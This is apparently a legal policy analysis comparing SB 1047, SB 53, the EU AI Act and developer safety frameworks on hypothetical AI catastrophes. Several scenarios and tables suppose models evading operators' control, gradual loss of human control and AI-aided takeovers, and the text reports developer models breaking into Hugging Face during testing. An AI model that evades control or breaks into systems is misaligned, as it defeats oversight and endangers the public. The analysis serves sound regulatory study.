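The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts, as UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* notes. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, according to CalMatters, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra will probably decide whether to sign them. Until then, SB 53's original categories remain in force.

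## The definitions compared on the same scenarios

The Hugging Face attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so it tested the laws' reporting rules more than their definitions of catastrophe. The table below applies SB 1047's "critical harm", SB 53's "catastrophic risk", the EU's "systemic risk" and the definition in a typical developer framework to seven larger, hypothetical events.

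OpenAI's Preparedness Framework serves here as the typical company framework. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* lists nearly the same three subjects for the main frontier companies.

In every scenario, the model is large enough for the law to apply, and its developer could foresee a material chance of the event. For the EU column, the event also happens in the EU. "Covered" means the better reading of the text includes the danger. "Unclear" means the arguments are close or the answer depends on a missing fact. The last column shows whether the framework requires the developer to test for the ability behind the event.

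| Event | SB 1047 | SB 53 | EU systemic risk | Developer framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A novice uses a model to release a pathogen that seriously injures 60 people | Unclear | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Criminals direct a cyberattack with AI help, costing $3 billion | Unclear | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| An AI error in a power grid kills 80 people | Covered | Not covered | Unclear | Not covered |
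| Forty separate AI failures kill ten people each | Unclear | Not covered | Unclear | Not covered |
| An AI persuasion campaign changes an election result | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Over many years, people lose control of their institutions to AI | Not covered | Not covered | Unclear | Not covered |
| A developer automates AI research, and its models improve faster than it can assess them | Unclear | Unclear | Covered | Covered |

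### Reasons for the contested marks

In the pathogen scenario, an outbreak injures 60 people and kills nobody. SB 1047 required "mass casualties", and a judge could doubt that this outbreak qualifies. OpenAI's framework covers the danger, even though 60 injuries is far fewer than the "thousands" it mentions, because OpenAI tests whether a model can help a novice rather than counting victims.

SB 53 excludes the cyberattack because people supervised the model. Whether SB 1047 covers it depends on the target and the kind of help the model gave. An attack on a national payment network probably counts if the model wrote precise instructions for it. Wiping a clothing chain's records probably doesn't, because the chain is not critical infrastructure.

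SB 1047's open final clause probably covers the grid failure, since it is hard to deny that 80 deaths are mass casualties. A court that limited the clause to attacks and crimes would disagree. In the EU, a provider could still argue that the danger is not specific to the most advanced models.

**The forty failures.** Suppose forty chemical plants use the same model to control their safety valves, and it fails at a different plant each week until 400 people have died. SB 1047 counted a "series of cyberattacks" together but had no such rule for accidents, so a court could have counted these deaths together or separately. The EU's definition fits better, because a flaw in a widely used model spreads along the value chain, though it is still doubtful whether the risk comes from the model's advanced capabilities, as that definition requires.

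**The election.** SB 1047's open clause was limited to harms to "public safety and security". A foreign government that picks a country's leader has arguably harmed that country's security, but it is hard to argue that this harm is comparable to mass casualties. The framework column depends on the developer, since Google DeepMind has a critical level for harmful manipulation and OpenAI's main framework does not.

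**The loss of institutions.** The EU's Code of Practice defines loss of control in terms of people's ability to direct, modify or shut down a model. In this scenario, every model might still have a working off switch, but using it would do too much harm. The Code also gives concentration of power and harm to democratic processes as examples for signatories to consider, so one could argue that it covers this scenario. SB 1047 fits less well because it required a covered model to cause or materially enable the harm, and here thousands of models each contribute a little.

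In the automated research scenario, nothing harmful has happened yet, so whether either California text applies depends on what the unassessed models could do. The developer cannot rule out that they would help with a weapon or evade control, but it could argue that a danger nobody has measured is not "foreseeable and material". That argument is weaker than it was a year ago. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes a September 2026 post in which OpenAI warned that AI could advance faster than people can understand or supervise, though it added that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today". The EU position is clearer because the Code lists self-improvement as a possible source of loss of control.

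### Which condition excludes which event

SB 53 clearly covers only one of the seven events. An event must pass three tests to be covered, according to the wording that AGORA reproduces.

| Event | Harm of the right kind and size | Listed pathway | Single incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattack | Yes | No | Yes |
| Grid failure | Yes | No | Yes |
| Forty failures | Only in total | No | No |
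| Election | No | No | Arguably |
| Loss of institutions | Probably not | No | No |
| Automated research | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The pathway list alone excludes the cyberattack and the grid failure, even though the cyberattack did three times the required damage.

The severity threshold excludes some events because the harm is too small and others because it is the wrong kind. None of the seven scenarios falls outside SB 53 only because it has too few victims, though the pathogen scenario would if it had injured 45 people. Size matters more in OpenAI's framework, where neither 80 nor 400 deaths count as severe harm. The stolen election is excluded from SB 53 for its kind of harm, however many people voted, because the law counts only deaths, serious injuries and property damage.

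SB 53 doesn't cover the forty failures, both because they are accidents and because they are separate incidents. To isolate the effect of the single-incident limit, suppose that the model evades its operators' control at every plant. Each failure now follows a listed pathway but still kills only ten people, so the 400 deaths don't count unless a court treats the failures as one incident.

This limit could matter most for cybercrime. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* cites FBI figures of $16.6 billion in reported losses from 859,532 complaints in 2024, or about $19,000 per complaint. If unsupervised AI agents committed a tenth of these crimes, they would cost victims about $1.7 billion a year, and no ordinary case would come anywhere near $1 billion. Reported losses are also only a small part of the total. The same paper uses an estimate of roughly $500 billion a year for cybercrime worldwide,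 with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. (That figure includes spending on defence, which SB 53 would probably not count.)

### What the lists leave out

Drafters could have chosen other pathways. Chin models six kinds of catastrophic risk, each as a hazard, an event and a consequence. Only three of the six kinds have a counterpart in SB 53.

| Risk | Hazard | Event | Consequence | Nearest pathway in SB 53 |
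|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | A model with the relevant abilities | Release of a CBRN agent | Mass injury and death | Help with weapons |
| Cyber offence | A model that can attack computer systems | A cyberattack | Damage to infrastructure or supply chains, or international conflict | Cyberattack without human oversight |
| Sudden loss of control | A superintelligent AI | The AI creates bioweapons and builds drones | Human extinction | Evading control |
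| Gradual loss of control | AI systems with general abilities | AI displaces human labour | People lose autonomy | None |
| Environmental | Data centres that use a lot of energy | Growing use of carbon-intensive energy | Environmental harm | None |
| Geopolitical | An unstable international environment | Almost any trigger | International conflict and war | None |

Chin chose the first three because developers already test for them. In each, a capable system causes harm through a fairly direct chain of events. Chin classes the other three as unintentional. They arise from how widely people use AI or how countries compete over it, so testing one model would reveal little about them.

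In Chin's scenario of gradual loss of control, employers adopt AI because it works well, people lose their jobs, and eventually many cannot afford basic necessities. Researchers call the wider process gradual disempowerment. Governments look after their people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and they would need them less if AI did the work. This can happen without meeting SB 53's third pathway, which requires a model to evade control, because people hand over control themselves through a series of reasonable decisions.

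Chin's historical comparison is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US share indices fell and rebounded in under half an hour after trading algorithms reacted to one another's sales. The fall temporarily erased almost $1 trillion of market value. Financial firms had been handing trading over to algorithms for years before the crash. If frontier models caused a similar crash by reacting to one another's trades, the crash would not follow any of the pathways SB 53 lists.

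A slow transfer of control can therefore end suddenly, which complicates the usual reason for leaving gradual harms out of developer frameworks. OpenAI tracks only dangers that are "instantaneous or irremediable". A slow harm can meet this criterion if it is irremediable, although people often read the phrase as excluding slow harms. A gradual loss of control over the courts or the army would seem to qualify if society could no longer reverse it. OpenAI's requirement that a risk be measurable is a bigger obstacle to including such harms, because there is no agreed test for how much control people have lost.

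Another omission is the danger that a small group could use AI to take power. Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse to obey. AI systems that did those jobs might not refuse. Chin uses Chile's 1973 military coup, which led to 17 years of dictatorship, as a precedent for a sudden takeover by AI. It is a closer precedent for a takeover by people with AI's help, which SB 53 handles badly. The models would obey their users, so they would not evade control, and killings that the plotters supervised would fall outside the crime pathway. The Act also excludes lawful federal activity, and plotters inside the federal government would claim that their use of AI was lawful.

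Harms that accumulate across many users are also missing. Hacker and colleagues describe collective harms that exceed the sum of individual losses. For example, if hundreds of employers screen applicants with the same biased model, the same people may be turned down everywhere. One rejection is a small harm, and the applicant can try elsewhere. Being shut out of a whole labour market is much worse, but it doesn't kill anyone or damage property.

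Lawmakers have good reasons to leave some of these dangers out of a law about AI developers. Chin acknowledges that gradual loss of control is difficult to manage at its source, because general ability is what makes AI useful, and that most of the work would have to come later, for instance by ensuring that people's economic needs are met. A developer cannot make the tax changes this might require. Other laws may also address some of these dangers better. Hacker and colleagues point out that the EU's Digital Services Act already requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess risks to civic debate and elections. A platform can see a persuasion campaign spreading through thousands of accounts, while the model's developer may see only ordinary requests for text.

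That division of labour works only if the two assessments fit together. Under a recital to the AI Act, when a very large platform builds a model into its service, the platform's own risk assessment is presumed to be enough unless significant new risks emerge. Hacker and colleagues warn that separate assessments can miss dangers from the combination, such as a model's mistake reaching millions of people through a search engine.

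Developers also have information that governments need, even when the developers cannot fix the problem themselves. They can see how many customers let a model approve loans or dismiss staff without review. The state could require them to publish these figures without holding them responsible for the wider effects on democracy.

### The case for and against outcome tests

The main advantage of an outcome test is that drafters do not have to predict how the harm will come about. A test with SB 53's thresholds but no pathway list would cover both the cyberattack and the grid failure. If it also added up separate deaths, it would cover the forty failures too.

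A common measure of harm, such as expected deaths, also makes dangers easier to compare. Koessler and colleagues argue that it lets a company divide its safety effort consistently. Without such a measure, the company may accept far more risk from cyberattacks than from weapons because different teams set the two thresholds. Setting limits in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing an estimate, that the risk was acceptable all along.

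Some industries already set numerical limits on risk. Koessler and colleagues cite a US aviation rule that the chance of a failure preventing safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Engineers in these industries can test components and learn from long operating records.

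AI developers have much less evidence to work from. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* estimates harm by multiplying the number of attempted attacks, their chance of success and the harm from each success. Breach records can show that an estimate for cyberattacks is wrong, but too few sophisticated biological attacks have been observed to check any of the three numbers.

A simplified example shows how much this matters. The paper divides a biological attack into six stages, each of which must succeed, so the overall chance is the product of the six. Suppose that each stage has a 50% chance:

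0.5⁶ ≈ 1.6%.

If a model makes the planning stage certain to succeed, the overall chance doubles from about 1.6% to 3.1%. If one of the physical stages has only a 1% chance of success, the same help raises the overall chance from about 0.03% to 0.06%. The model would get the same score on a planning test in both cases, but the overall chance differs by a factor of 50. These probabilities are invented, and according to the paper, laboratory automation may be making the physical stages easier. Existing tests mostly measure the stages that depend on knowledge, so a developer has to guess at the rest.

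Koessler and colleagues also warn that risk thresholds give companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. When the true probability might be 0.03% or 1.6%, a company under pressure to release a product can choose the lower figure, and others can't prove it wrong.

An outcome test may also cover ordinary accidents. Suppose an airline's mechanics use a frontier model to summarise maintenance records, the model leaves out a note about a cracked part, and the resulting crash kills 150 people. If the only test were whether the model materially contributed to more than 50 deaths, the crash would count as an AI catastrophe. The developer might then have to plan for accidents in aviation, shipping, medicine and every other field where customers use its model. Aviation regulators already investigate crashes and know far more about aircraft maintenance than the developer does.

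This is awkward for anyone who wants the law to cover the grid failure, because the two events are so similar. In both, a model made an unintentional error in an industry that has its own regulator. One possible distinction is that one model controlled the grid, while the airline's mechanics could have read the records themselves. Another is that a flaw in a model used by many utilities could cause many blackouts at once. Neither distinction depends on the number of deaths, so drafters who rely on either one are adding a pathway requirement to the definition.

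### The case for and against pathway tests

Developers can apply a pathway test before anyone is hurt. In August 2026, OpenAI was unable to rule out that Astra met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, concluded that the model did meet it. OpenAI did not have to predict who would attack what, or how much the damage would cost. It reached this conclusion before releasing the model, when stronger safeguards could still help.

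A list also gives companies fair notice. This matters more as penalties grow, because it is unfair to fine a company for overlooking a danger the law never described.

The results of pathway tests are still open to dispute. Anthropic ran trials comparing how well experts wrote biological protocols with and without a model's help, and set a warning level of twice the unaided score. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Claude Opus 4 raised scores by a factor of 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.97. The trials were small and Anthropic published no confidence intervals, so the true effect of Opus 4.5 may have reached the warning level, or may have been no larger than that of Opus 4.

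Lists of pathways also go out of date, and their wording can come to describe ordinary models. In April 2026 Anthropic conceded that many existing models had already passed its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, if the threshold was taken "at face value". The company considered that reading too literal and said it would probably revise the text. That may be the right decision, but a company that rewrites a threshold after its models have reached it cannot expect outsiders to trust its stated reason.

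Other lists include a risk but no longer match where it arises. Cybersecurity had been on OpenAI's list for years, but the framework had concentrated on safeguards for release, and the Hugging Face attack came from models still being tested. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company is now rewriting the framework.

A company can also remove a risk from its own policy. Anthropic's scaling policy once named cyberattacks as a possible danger without setting a threshold for them, and the February 2026 version removed the category. Five months later, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic still covers cyberattacks in the separate document it keeps for regulators. This suggests that an imperfect legal list can still be useful, because a company cannot shorten it on its own.

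### Possible remedies

One remedy is to end a closed list with an open clause, as SB 1047 did. Adding that clause to SB 53 would probably make the grid failure a catastrophic risk, and might do the same for the human-directed cyberattack if it endangered public safety. The clause would not cover the election unless the legislature also widened the kinds of harm that count.

If the clause creates only a duty to look for unlisted dangers, it is less open to the usual objection that companies cannot test for dangers nobody has named. The legislature could require a developer to describe the most serious unlisted danger it has found, and penalise it for hiding what it found but not for failing to foresee everything. The EU's Code works somewhat like this, since signatories must search for other systemic risks as well as assess the four named ones. A developer might still search half-heartedly,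 so a regulator could give every developer a few scenarios to consider, including at least one in which the model makes an unintentional error.

Another remedy is to let a regulator update the definition. SB 1047 provided for yearly inflation adjustments to its dollar thresholds for critical harm, and SB 53 has no similar provision. Neither text lets an agency add a pathway. A future law could let an agency do so after public consultation, since judging whether models have gained a new capability is mostly a technical question. Elected legislators would still set the number of deaths that counts as a catastrophe, which is a question of values. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate actors to set risk thresholds, so they might give an agency more freedom than this proposal does.

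Letting an agency update the list of pathways by regulation would make the law less predictable, and companies would lobby the agency as they lobby the legislature. A delay of several months between adding a pathway and enforcing the addition would give developers time to design tests. For a sudden danger, the agency could require a report immediately and postpone only the penalties.

The severity threshold could also change from one number to a sliding scale. Regulators in other industries often set several limits, so that the permitted frequency of an accident falls as the number of victims rises. A law might, for example, accept at most a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of killing ten or more people, and at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing 100 or more. A 90% chance of 40 deaths, which falls outside SB 53's casualty test, would far exceed the first limit. A 1% chance of 1,000 deaths would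 exceed both. The scale removes the jump at 50 victims, but it depends on probabilities that developers cannot yet estimate reliably, so for now it would work better as a planning guide than as a basis for fines.

The most promising remedy is to use different definitions for different duties, because an overly broad definition does more harm under some duties than others. If a definition covers one danger too many, a developer with a planning duty writes a few unnecessary pages, but an emergency shutdown may deprive hospitals and utilities of a system they rely on. Planning can therefore use a broad outcome test that includes accidents, while a shutdown should require strong evidence of severe and imminent harm. Testing before release needs a list of specific abilities for engineers to test. Incident reporting works best with events that a developer can observe, whether or not they hurt anyone.

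Separate definitions would also help with the automated research in the last scenario. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes a trigger for it that is met when a new model breaks the normal trend in measured AI progress. This trigger does not mention harm, and it would be a poor definition of catastrophe because faster progress may do a great deal of good. It could still be a sensible reason to require another assessment before the developer continues.

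For the gradual loss of institutions, the duty should probably fall mainly on government. Congress has told federal officials to report on global catastrophic risks every ten years, which is too slow for a technology that changes every few months. An annual report could track how many public decisions AI systems make without human review, and whether agencies could still do the work without those systems.

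Several definitions would make a statute longer and easier to misread, and companies already have to compare the laws of three states and the EU. Drafters could reduce the confusion by giving each term its own complete test. SB 53 only partly does this, so a dispute about its planning definition can also delay an incident report.
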